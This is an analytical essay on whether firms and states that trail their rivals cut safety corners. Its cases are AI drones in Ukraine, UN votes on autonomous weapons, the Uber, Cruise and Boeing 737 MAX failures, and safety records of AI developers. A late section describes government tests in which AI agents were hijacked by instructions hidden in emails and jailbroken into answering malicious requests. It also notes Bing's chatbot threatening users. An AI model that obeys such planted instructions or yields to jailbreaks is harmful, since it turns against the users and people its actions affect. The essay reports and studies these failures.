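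In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither side was yet using AI drones at scale. In August 2026 UNITED24, which is backed by Ukraine's government, gave success rates "as high as" 95 per cent for interceptor drones with AI assistance, and credited interceptors with nearly 30 per cent of aerial kills. The 95 per cent figure is a maximum, not an average. It is also much easier to shoot down an attack drone safely in an open sky than to pick out a soldier safely in a village. Neither army publishes how often its software chooses the wrong target, which would show how much risk it has accepted.

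Manufacturers have tended to predict faster progress than has occurred. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, head of the Ukrainian drone company The Fourth Law, told The Public that thousands of fully autonomous systems might appear by 2026.

### Which side is the laggard?

Ukraine has the smaller army but a quick and inventive drone industry. Sass thought Ukraine was ahead in ground robots. It also has years of combat video for training software, and its defence AI chief told Hunder (2026), in *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*, that the side with more data and a better understanding of it would gain the advantage. So although Ukraine is weaker overall, it isn't clearly behind in autonomous weapons.

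Russia has the larger army and a weaker AI industry, but a country that is behind in building AI can evidently still use what others have built. At the start of the war, Russia could not make long-range attack drones in large numbers and turned to Iran for help. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in 2025 that one of Russia's newest attack drones, the V2U, carried an American Nvidia processor on a Chinese-made computer. *How AI is fighting in the war in Ukraine* (Poda, 2026) describes a report by the American AI company Anthropic that Russian operators had handed espionage and weapons work to AI agents.

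Russia automated anyway. According to Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*, the first confirmed combat use of a Shahed, an Iranian-designed long-range attack drone, with a camera and an AI module was in June 2025. That October, Ukrainian forces near Pokrovsk intercepted a V2U drone, which Frontliner describes as able to identify and select targets by itself. In 2026, Russia presented the Geran-4, which uses machine vision to detect and strike targets.

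Both of these armies moved from drones that a pilot controls throughout an attack to drones that can finish one alone, which suggests that risk-taking isn't limited to the side that is behind. The simplest explanation is that both face jamming and heavy losses. They may also be copying each other, as players did in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment.

Hardly any case could count against the claim about laggards if being behind in anything is enough, because almost every army is behind its rival in something. A defender of the claim could use this broad reading to count both Ukraine, which may lag in soldiers, and Russia, which may lag in AI, as laggards.

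The drones with optical cables offer a better test. Both armies have used them, and they leave the pilot in control. An army's rank is the same whether its drones use radio or cable, so rank can't explain why it removes the pilot's control only from the radio drones. Jamming can explain this because it disrupts radio signals but not signals sent through a cable. The shortage of soldiers explains a different change, the move to several machines per operator. NDTV reported that the head of Ukraine's Defense Artificial Intelligence Center described the pressure by telling the Associated Press that AI was "about our survival".

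A country's rank in AI might still influence how much autonomy it gives its weapons. If Frontliner is right about the V2U, Russia, the side behind in AI, has fielded a weapon that Ukraine's rules would forbid. But Frontliner is a Ukrainian outlet describing an enemy weapon, and the two countries differ in many other ways. Ukraine depends on Western governments whose voters care about civilian deaths, which gives it a reason for caution that Russia doesn't share.

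The risk to civilians also depends on what the drones replace. Ukraine uses minefields to cover gaps in its infantry, and once the mines are laid, they kill whoever steps on them without any further human decision. A drone that locks on to a vehicle chosen by a pilot is under much closer control. Replacing artillery or mines with such drones could reduce the risk to civilians, while replacing piloted drones with ones that choose their own targets would probably increase it.

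### American policy and the dispute with Anthropic

The United States isn't desperate for soldiers the way Ukraine is, and no country is ahead of it in AI. Its policy, Directive 3000.09, still permits weapons with no human in the loop, and a new version was due in early September 2026. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that President Trump promised American dominance in autonomous weapons in his 2025 National Security Strategy, and that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, followed in January 2026 with a memo on adopting AI faster.

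Hegseth's department then clashed with Anthropic, whose Claude models it was using on classified networks. The Pentagon wanted the right to use the models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February 2026 that partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine were vital to defending democracies, and that fully autonomous ones might prove necessary too. He objected that the best AI systems were not yet reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons.

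The Pentagon replied that it did not want to use AI for weapons without human involvement, but that a supplier could not decide which lawful missions the armed forces carried out. When Anthropic refused to change its position, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military supply chain, a label the government normally reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Anthropic challenged this in court. OpenAI, another leading developer, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

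In the dispute, a leading military power fought to remove a limit that one of its best suppliers considered necessary for safety, though this doesn't prove that the Pentagon was about to field such weapons. American officials justify their hurry by pointing to China, so the fear of losing a lead seems to affect them much as the fear of being behind is supposed to affect a laggard. The company that resisted was also near the front of its field, so both the pressure and the caution came from leaders.

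China has said less, but in a 2022 paper for the United Nations talks in Geneva, it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It described these as lethal, free of any human control during the whole mission, indiscriminate in killing, impossible to switch off once launched, and able to learn in ways that go beyond what people expect. Hardly any army would want such a weapon. If a weapon needs all five features to fall under the ban, adding an off switch would exempt it. China can therefore support a ban in principle without giving up anything it is likely to build.

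### How states voted at the United Nations

If weakness in AI made states want riskier weapons, countries with little military AI should be the ones resisting limits. The UN General Assembly has voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons every year since 2023. According to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, the 2025 resolution urged the Geneva talks to finish the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations", but banned nothing.

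In December 2024 the Assembly adopted that year's text by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Human Rights Watch (2024) named the countries that opposed it or abstained, and noted that many were investing heavily in military AI. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee, where every member state also has a vote, approved the new text by 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions. The table compares some of the votes, using the United Nations voting record for 2025.

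| State | December 2024 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | For | Against |
| Israel | Abstained | Against |
| Russia | Against | Against |
| North Korea | Against | Against |
| China | Abstained | Abstained |
| Poland | Abstained | Abstained |
| India | Abstained | For |
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | Abstained | For |
| Ukraine | Abstained | No vote recorded |

In December 2025, the full UN General Assembly voted 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, for a resolution on autonomous weapons, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it. In autumn 2026, 163 states voted in favour in the First Committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

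Most of the states in favour have little or no military AI. The 31 sponsors of the 2025 text included Austria, Kiribati, Sierra Leone and Sri Lanka, but none of the leading military powers. Of the six opponents that December, the United States and Israel are among the most advanced users of military AI, while Belarus, Burundi and North Korea are far behind. So lagging in military AI did not generally lead states to oppose limits. Pakistan, whose fear of a stronger neighbour has shaped its nuclear forces, voted for the text in November 2025.

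Rank in AI also does not explain the most important change. The United States supported the resolution in 2024 and opposed it in 2025, when it still led in AI but had a new president.

A state with no autonomous weapons and no prospect of building them gives up very little by voting in favour, and a binding treaty would restrain its stronger neighbours more. Weak states may therefore support limits out of self-interest as well as principle, and their votes can't show what they would do with the technology in a war. Sudan voted for the resolution in November 2025 during a civil war in which drone strikes have killed many civilians, though the reports don't suggest that those drones chose their own targets.

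Some states that voted for the text also had doubts that the totals don't show. In the same committee session, India, Japan, South Korea, Latvia, Lithuania and Romania abstained on one of its main paragraphs before voting for the whole. In 2025, Britain, France and the United States opposed a separate resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems that use AI, although all three had already committed themselves to human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

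### The talks in Geneva

Getting states to accept binding rules is harder. They negotiate these in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions need consensus, so a single country can block them. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to start negotiating from a draft. Al-Monitor (2026) describes a version that required "context appropriate human judgment and control" over weapons that identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. In September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text defining such weapons, according to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

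The convention's review conference that November was supposed to decide what came next. Deen (2026) reports in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that the United States and Russia resisted most strongly. After all-night talks, the delegates agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that Russia had insisted on dropping the words "prohibitions and restrictions". Nobody has settled whether the instrument will be legally binding.

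BriefTea's *Russia blocks UN treaty on autonomous weapons, defying 100+ nations*, a summary of a Guardian report, reports that more than 100 states wanted binding law, but that Britain, France and Germany also resisted it. All three had voted for the UN resolution a year earlier. Of the five states that resisted, Russia is behind in AI and the United States is ahead, but all have large arms industries and expect to build or buy such weapons. These interests seem to predict a state's position on binding law better than its rank in AI does.

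Fear of attack also matters. Ukraine and Poland, which border Russia and its ally Belarus, never opposed the resolution but didn't back it in 2024. If the Geneva talks fail, the states that want a treaty could write one without the major powers, as others did when they banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997. But members might leave such a treaty if they felt threatened. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave the landmine ban because of the threat from Russia.

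## Self-driving cars and the Boeing 737 MAX

Armies seldom publish their reasons for loosening control over weapons, but accident investigators can obtain a company's emails, test records and contracts. Those documents can help show whether a firm took a risk because it was behind. Anyone who makes that claim has to establish how far behind the firm was, which safeguard it dropped, and whether it dropped the safeguard because it was behind. Uber, Cruise and Boeing have faced detailed investigations. Tesla has not faced one over its robotaxis, so there is less evidence about its motives.

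### How far Uber trailed Waymo

Google began the self-driving project that became Waymo in 2009, and Uber started its own in 2015. In notes from that September, which Naked Security found in court evidence, an Uber manager described "increasing pressure" to catch up with Google and to deploy 100,000 driverless cars in 2020. Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, thought the company's survival depended on the technology and was annoyed at trailing Waymo, according to the Reuters reporters Levine and Somerville.

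The usual measure of progress was how far a car drove before a human had to take over. Engadget's *Alphabet is better than Uber at self-driving cars* (2017) gives California figures of about 1 mile for Uber, 146 for Nissan and 5,128 for Waymo. It attributes much of the gap to experience: Uber's cars had driven just over 20,000 miles autonomously, while Waymo's had driven more than 635,000 in 2016 alone. Uber later struggled to reach a target of 13 miles per intervention. According to Business Insider, Waymo reported over 5,500 miles per intervention in California in 2017, and General Motors (GM), which owned Cruise, reported 1,200. Companies drove on different roads and had some discretion over which interventions to report, but these differences can hardly explain a gap of several hundredfold.

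Waymo sued Uber for allegedly stealing trade secrets, and its lawyers produced texts between Kalanick and Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had left Google. Levandowski wrote that they should find "all the shortcuts" they could, and Kalanick agreed with him that second place was the first loser, according to CBS News' *Ex-Uber CEO Weaves Tale Of Google Betrayal In Legal Battle*. The texts are good evidence that Uber's leaders hated being behind, but poor evidence about road safety, because the case concerned trade secrets and both men had lost their jobs before Uber cut the number of operators in its test cars.

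### The second operator and the brakes

Until autumn 2017, two Uber employees rode in each test car. One watched the road, ready to take over, while the other recorded problems on a laptop. *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) reports that Uber then gave both jobs to one person, despite some employees' safety concerns. Uber told investigators that a new tablet had made the recording easier and that using one employee per car let it run more cars.

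On 18 March 2018, one of these cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, investigated. The table shows the last seconds before the crash, as reconstructed in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | The operator |
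|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg, but not as a pedestrian | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Registered an imminent collision and held back the brakes for one second | Looking down |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently | Looking at the road again |
| 0.02 | Still no emergency braking | Began to steer away |

The software kept reclassifying Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

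Engineers had added the one-second delay because the software raised false alarms and a needless emergency stop could also cause a crash. If, after that second, hard braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software would not brake hard even to reduce the impact. The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour when it hit her.

The Volvo that Uber had modified came with its own emergency braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said the two systems' radars might interfere with each other, and that the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Within nine months of the crash, Uber had resolved the conflict by moving its own radars to another frequency and working with Volvo to set priorities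 for the brakes.

The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and spent about a third of the drive looking down. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. Uber had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely checked the recordings. The NTSB also found that removing the second operator had taken away a safeguard and given the remaining operator more to do, but it did not mention competition in any of its findings.

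### Why Uber took the risk

The evidence about Uber's motives comes mainly from Business Insider, whose reporter interviewed seven current and former employees in 2018 and read internal emails. The employees described pressure to catch up with competitors and a more immediate worry that Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, might close the self-driving unit. The unit's managers wanted to impress him with a smooth ride in about April 2018.

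In November 2017, an Uber product team set a goal of no more than one "bad experience" per ride for a public demonstration. Two days later, engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's emergency manoeuvres. They gave safety as the reason, since sudden braking could endanger other drivers. An employee pointed out that gentler responses would also make the ride smoother. The timing suggests that the engineers may have been trying to please Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, but the email does not show this.

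The link to the removal of the second operator is a little stronger. Employees said that using one person per car let the unit log more miles without doubling its staff, and companies at the time treated miles as a measure of progress. Uber later admitted that some of its metrics had created "perverse incentives". Some employees also received bonuses for reaching milestones quickly.

Uber's lag mattered partly because it gave Khosrowshahi a reason to close the self-driving unit. The unit's directors earned around $1 million a year, so they had far more to lose from cancellation than Uber's shareholders did. They were in a similar position to a political leader gambling for resurrection.

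Inexperience probably contributed too. Uber's self-driving unit had no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan, and it underestimated how quickly people stop watching a machine that usually works. Waymo had learned this from tests in which employees napped and used their phones at the wheel. Its chief executive described those tests to reporters in October 2017, just as Uber was removing the second operator from its test cars.

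But Uber's own staff had also warned its managers. Days before Herzberg's death, the head of Uber's self-driving trucks wrote in an email that a car had been "damaged nearly every other day" in February (Sherman, 2018, *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality*). Uber's records for the NTSB listed only 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode over 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. The email may have also included minor damage and crashes under human control. Even so, managers who ignore such a warning cannot claim that they simply didn't know about the risk.

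After the crash, Uber stopped testing its self-driving cars for nine months, while Waymo and GM kept testing theirs. Uber resumed on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles per hour, with two operators in the car and a camera that raised an alarm if the driver looked away. It had fallen further behind, but it had become more careful. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020.

### Cruise and the dragged pedestrian

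Cruise was a less obvious laggard. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and Cruise followed in San Francisco in 2021. But by June 2022 Cruise was charging for driverless rides in San Francisco, before Waymo could do so there. That November GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, told investors "we have the lead right now", according to Axios' *Cruise, Waymo push robotaxis amid doubts about self-driving tech* (2022).

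Cruise expanded quickly despite a federal safety investigation, planning services in Phoenix and Austin and aiming for $1 billion in revenue in 2025 (Transport Topics, *GM's Cruise Expands Robotaxi Service Despite Federal Safety Probe*). Waymo, the leader, was also expanding, and it had removed the safety drivers from its cars, as Cruise had. Guzman (2023), in *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers*, found that both companies' cars were disrupting traffic.

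Cruise's cars still relied on remote workers, who had to intervene every 2.5 to 5 miles, according to a New York Times report cited by Michigan Public (2023). Electrek described internal documents that raised doubts about whether the cars would take extra care around children. Cruise replied that its driverless cars had always outperformed a human benchmark.

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a self-driving Cruise car, which also hit her. The Cruise car stopped, then moved again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what employees had told the authorities, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with a California regulator. An attached engineering study found that an ordinary driver would probably have hit the woman too, but that an attentive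 driver would not have driven on without checking what had happened.

The car drove on because its software had registered a side collision instead of a frontal one. The software responded more mildly to side collisions, by moving the car to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but because of a map error, the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop. Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles to correct the software.

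By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. In meetings with the mayor's office, the federal road-safety regulator and California's Department of Motor Vehicles, staff tried to play the full 45-second video but did not mention the dragging aloud. Internet problems probably kept officials from seeing it properly. Journalists saw a shorter clip that ended before the Cruise car hit her. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October.

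Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but did not find that employees had set out to mislead them. However, its clients were Cruise and GM, and it did not interview the regulators. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

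Messages in the law firm's report do link Cruise's silence to its ambitions. Executives felt "under siege" from news stories that blamed Cruise for the whole accident while it was trying to expand in San Francisco. But the lawyers' review did not cover the safety of the cars, so their report cannot establish whether competition had led Cruise to test less. Critics said it had neglected safety as it grew, according to The Star's *The very slow restart of GM's Cruise driverless car business* (2024). That is plausible, but their criticism is much weaker evidence than a document showing that a manager had cancelled a test to keep up with Waymo would be.

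### Tesla's robotaxis

In 2023, Tesla was more cautious than Cruise in one respect, because it still required customers to supervise its driving software at all times. Fortune (2023) called this shrewd. Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a small fleet and an employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car. Waymo had begun its service in Phoenix nearly five years earlier, and by June 2025 it was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week. In January 2026, Tesla began offering some rides with no employee on board.

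Tesla was therefore clearly behind in driverless service, and it removed a safeguard. No investigator has published internal documents explaining why. Elon Musk, its chief executive, had predicted in 2019 that there would be a million robotaxis within about a year, and later publicly promised to remove the monitors from many Austin cars by the end of 2025. Pressure to keep such promises could explain the decision just as well as pressure from Waymo. Tesla might also have judged that its software had become good enough.

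Tesla had reported 14 robotaxi crashes in Austin to the federal regulator by mid-January 2026. Outsiders estimated that its robotaxis had driven roughly 800,000 miles there, which works out to about one crash per 57,000 miles. With so few crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000. Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. By the company's own analysis, they had about 90 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers in the same cities.

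These records are hard to compare:

- **Severity:** Tesla's count includes minor bumps and crashes that other drivers caused, while Waymo's comparison covers only serious injuries.
- **Exposure:** The companies drive in different places, at different speeds and times of day. A small fleet may also go a long time without a serious crash by luck.
- **Reporting:** Tesla has asked the regulator to withhold its descriptions of crashes, so outsiders often can't judge who was at fault.

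Nearly all of Tesla's 14 crashes also happened with a safety monitor in the car. The crashes may suggest that Tesla's software was less safe than Waymo's, but they can't show whether the risk changed once the monitors left.

### Boeing's answer to the A320neo

Boeing delivered more airliners than Airbus in every year from 2012 to 2018, but in 2011 it was behind in one product, fuel-efficient single-aisle jets. In December 2010, Airbus had announced the A320neo, an existing design with new engines that would burn about 15 per cent less fuel. In July 2011, American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus jets.

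Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, but within weeks it decided to put new engines on its 737, a design from the 1960s. Airlines could buy the result, the 737 MAX, years sooner than a new aircraft, and their 737 pilots could switch to it with little training.

The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. Boeing first designed it to act only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, but later extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far.

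MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors for the nose's angle. If that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing knew how to guard against this, because a related system on its KC-46 military tanker compared two sensors. Pilots of the 737 MAX did not know MCAS existed because Boeing had left it out of their manuals.

Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in all.

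In its investigation, published in September 2020, the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that competition with the A320neo had put Boeing under great financial pressure, which led it to try to cut costs and stay on schedule. The committee criticised Boeing for withholding information and criticised the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for weak oversight.

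The committee's evidence is strongest on training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training before flying the MAX. In 2013, employees noted that presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to more demanding certification and training. Boeing therefore had a commercial reason to play down the software. It had also been warned of the danger in 2012, when a test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to a fault of this kind and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within 4 seconds.

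There is less evidence about why Boeing used one sensor. Its engineers had judged that pilots could handle an MCAS failure, and they did not properly revisit that judgement after making the software more powerful. No document made public shows a manager choosing one sensor to catch up with Airbus. An engineer did complain that managers had rejected another safety feature, a backup check on airspeed, because of its cost and possible effect on pilot training.

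Boeing would have wanted to avoid extra pilot training even if it had not been behind. Airlines save money when their pilots can move easily between models, and Airbus sold the A320neo on the same advantage. Being behind made delay more expensive for Boeing and gave customers such as Southwest more bargaining power. By the time of the first crash, Boeing had about 5,000 orders for the MAX and had closed much of the gap with Airbus, but it still resisted grounding the aircraft until after the second crash.

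Boeing best supports the claim about laggards of these cases, because investigators linked pressure on the 737 MAX programme to a specific rival product. Boeing was also rich and experienced, like the large Japanese shipbuilders that expanded when their results disappointed.

### Laggards that stopped, and lapses at Waymo

Other companies quit when they fell behind. Ford withdrew its support from Argo AI, a rival of Cruise, in 2022. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said profitable, large-scale driverless cars were a long way off. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, citing cost and growing competition. Contest theory predicts such exits when a company is too far behind for a gamble to help it catch up.

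These companies left mainly to save money, so their decisions don't prove that they cared more about safety, but they do show that a laggard can leave instead of cutting corners. A laggard can also wait, as Cruise's new managers suggested in early 2024 when they told reporters they were in no rush to return to the road.

Waymo has a large lead, but it has still had lapses and accepted risks. In January 2026, one of its cars hit a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The NTSB and the federal road-safety regulator both opened investigations. Waymo had already recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because some had driven past stopped school buses. School officials in Austin had asked it to keep its cars off the road while buses were loading and unloading, but it continued to operate. Waymo may have trusted its planned software fix, or may not have wanted to interrupt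 its service.

### Why crash investigations mislead

Official investigations usually begin after something has gone wrong. For example, the completed cases in the NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* all involve a crash, so they would not include a company that fell behind, kept two operators in every car and shut down without a crash.

Most industries have few leaders and many laggards, which can create a false pattern in crash investigations. Suppose an industry has 20 leaders and 80 laggards, and one in ten companies in each group drops a safeguard. If half of those 2 leaders and 8 laggards then have a serious crash, investigators will study 1 leader and 4 laggards. Four in five of the reckless companies in their reports will be laggards, although being behind did not make a company more likely to drop the safeguard.

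Fleet size can distort the sample in the other direction. A leader with a hundred times as many cars on the road will have more crashes even if each car is much safer, so a simple count of investigations could make the leader look reckless.

Hindsight is a further problem. Almost every company has emails about beating its rivals, but outsiders rarely read them unless there is a crash or a lawsuit. The Waymo trial also revealed Google documents about plans to "consume" all of Uber's profits by 2025. If a Google car had just killed someone, journalists might have quoted those plans as proof that ambition had overridden safety.

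A fairer test would start with every company in an industry and record how far ahead or behind each one was before anyone knew which would have crashes. California makes this partly possible for self-driving cars, because companies need a permit to test there and have had to report their miles and human interventions each year. Researchers could check whether companies that fell behind in one year were more likely to remove operators or expand to harder streets in the next. They would need to include companies that gave up their permits, since leaving out careful laggards that quit would make laggards as a group seem more reckless than they are.

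## Safety testing at AI developers that trail the leaders

The claim that laggards take more risks can be tested more fairly among AI developers than among self-driving car companies, because independent reviewers grade leading and lagging AI developers together, without waiting for an accident. The comparison is still rough, because there are only about ten developers, they keep much of their testing secret, and a new model can change their ranking overnight.

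### Bard and Bing

In the best-known early example of haste, Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, two months after OpenAI's ChatGPT had alarmed Google's managers. An advertisement showed Bard making a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Bloomberg later reported that employees who tried Bard before its release in March had called it a "pathological liar", and that a senior manager had overruled her team's assessment that it wasn't ready. Google replied that responsible AI remained a priority.

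Microsoft announced a chatbot for its search engine, Bing, the day after Google announced Bard. In long conversations, the Bing chatbot threatened some users and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. Within about ten days of the launch, Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions.

Google was behind in products more than in technology, because it had already built a similar chatbot, LaMDA, but had held it back partly to protect its reputation. Microsoft had only about 3 per cent of the search market, but its partnership with OpenAI gave it a better language model than anyone else was offering. Both companies hurried, Google to defend a search business that earned over $160 billion a year and Microsoft because it had so little of that business to lose.

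### Capability and safety grades

The broadest comparison of safety practices is the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI. The institute gave seven outside experts evidence on 37 indicators, such as testing for dangerous abilities and protection for whistleblowers, and averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A).

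| Developer | Home | Score | Published safety framework | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | United States and Britain | 2.01 | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | No | No |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | Yes | No |
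| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | No | No |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | No | No |

Of the nine companies, the three with the best safety scores also made the most capable models. If safety and capability were unrelated, the chance of the same three topping both lists would be only 1 in 84. The same three were also clearly ahead of the rest in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

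Data from nine companies can't show that being behind causes carelessness. The companies also aren't independent cases, since former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic and took many of the same ideas about safety with them. The index depends heavily on what companies disclose. The five that answered the survey average 1.83 and the four that didn't average 0.58, so part of the gap may come from secrecy. The reviewers also knew which company they were grading, which could have raised the scores of those with good reputations.

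Below the top three, capability predicts the safety scores less well. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) combines many benchmarks into one capability scale. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts Z.ai's best model, released in June 2026, level with an OpenAI model from December 2025. Z.ai was about six months behind, yet it scored higher on safety than xAI, Elon Musk's much richer company, which had competed for the lead in capability a year earlier.

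Changes over time are more informative than one set of grades because they compare a company with its own past. By 2025 Meta had fallen behind and was spending billions of dollars on researchers and computing power to catch up. If lagging companies cut more corners, Meta should have done so then, but it rose from sixth place in the index to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework. xAI fell from fourth to seventh and, for the first time, didn't return the survey. This evidence covers only two companies over about half a year, and they moved in opposite directions.

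### Late system cards

A developer usually reports its safety tests in a system card, which also describes the model's abilities and safeguards. If the card appears on the day of release, outsiders can check the developer's reasoning before many people depend on the model. In 2025, both leading and trailing developers published system cards late.

| Model | Developer's position at the time | When it published its safety results |
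|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, January | Behind, but closer than most experts had expected | About eight months later |
| OpenAI's deep research, February | Leading | About three weeks later |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, March | At or near the top of public rankings | About three weeks later |
| Meta's Llama 4, April | Behind | Same day, but briefly |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1, April | Leading, though this was not its strongest model | No separate card |
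| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, May | Leading | Same day, at length |
| xAI's Grok 4, July | At the top of one independent ranking | About six weeks later |

Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers report safety tests. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. A late card therefore doesn't prove that a developer skipped the tests. Google said it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card because the release was experimental, and OpenAI said GPT-4.1 didn't need one because it was not a frontier model.

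xAI is often the first example in arguments about reckless laggards, but in July 2025 it had, at least briefly, caught up. It was a newcomer, barely two years old, and its poor record since then has causes that have little to do with rank. The index's reviewers found "gaping holes" in its risk assessment and no sign of a meaningful safety team. They also criticised it over reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of real people, including children. xAI restricted the image tools after a public outcry in January 2026. Musk had promoted Grok as less restricted than its competitors. A company with few users may choose permissiveness to stand out, which would be one way for a weak market position to lead to weaker safeguards, but Musk's own views explain it just as well.

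### Government tests of Chinese models

Scores that depend on published documents can confuse silence with carelessness. Direct tests of models avoid this. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three models from DeepSeek with four American ones. The testers tried two kinds of attack:

- **Hijacking:** An attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working, such as an email. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow such instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and stole passwords.
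- **Jailbreaking:** A user words a request so as to get around the model's refusals. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models.

These differences are too large to dismiss, though the test partly favoured the American companies. CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded files, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so it tested them without any filters that DeepSeek adds to its online service. In a paper on R1 that Nature published shortly before the American report, DeepSeek rated the model's own safety as moderate, similar to that of an OpenAI model from 2024, and said that its filters made the model considerably safer. Businesses that download the model don't get those filters, so CAISI's figures are the relevant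 ones for them. The US commerce secretary also used the results to argue that "American AI dominates", which is a reason to look for confirmation from other testers.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 shows that a Chinese developer behind the frontier can do better. It resisted every publicly known hijacking attack that CAISI tried, and it withstood newly designed attacks for longer than other open-weight models, though not as long as the closed American ones. Jailbreaks often made its answers to dangerous questions less detailed. Yet its capability scores were close to those of DeepSeek's newer V4 Pro. On a test of converting software between programming languages, for example, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent, V4 Pro 44 per cent and a leading OpenAI model 78 per cent. Developers behind the frontier evidently still have a lot of choice about how secure their models are.

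GLM-5.2 did worse on other safeguards. It answered more sensitive questions about biology than the American models did, and it never refused in ten tasks that involved writing working attacks on a web browser's software. One possible reason is that a company short of money fixes the faults its customers notice and neglects the rest. If an agent is hijacked, its owner loses money and complains to the developer, but a biological weapon would mostly harm people who never bought anything from Z.ai. One model isn't enough to confirm this, but the results fit the premise that laggards don't count all the harm they might do.

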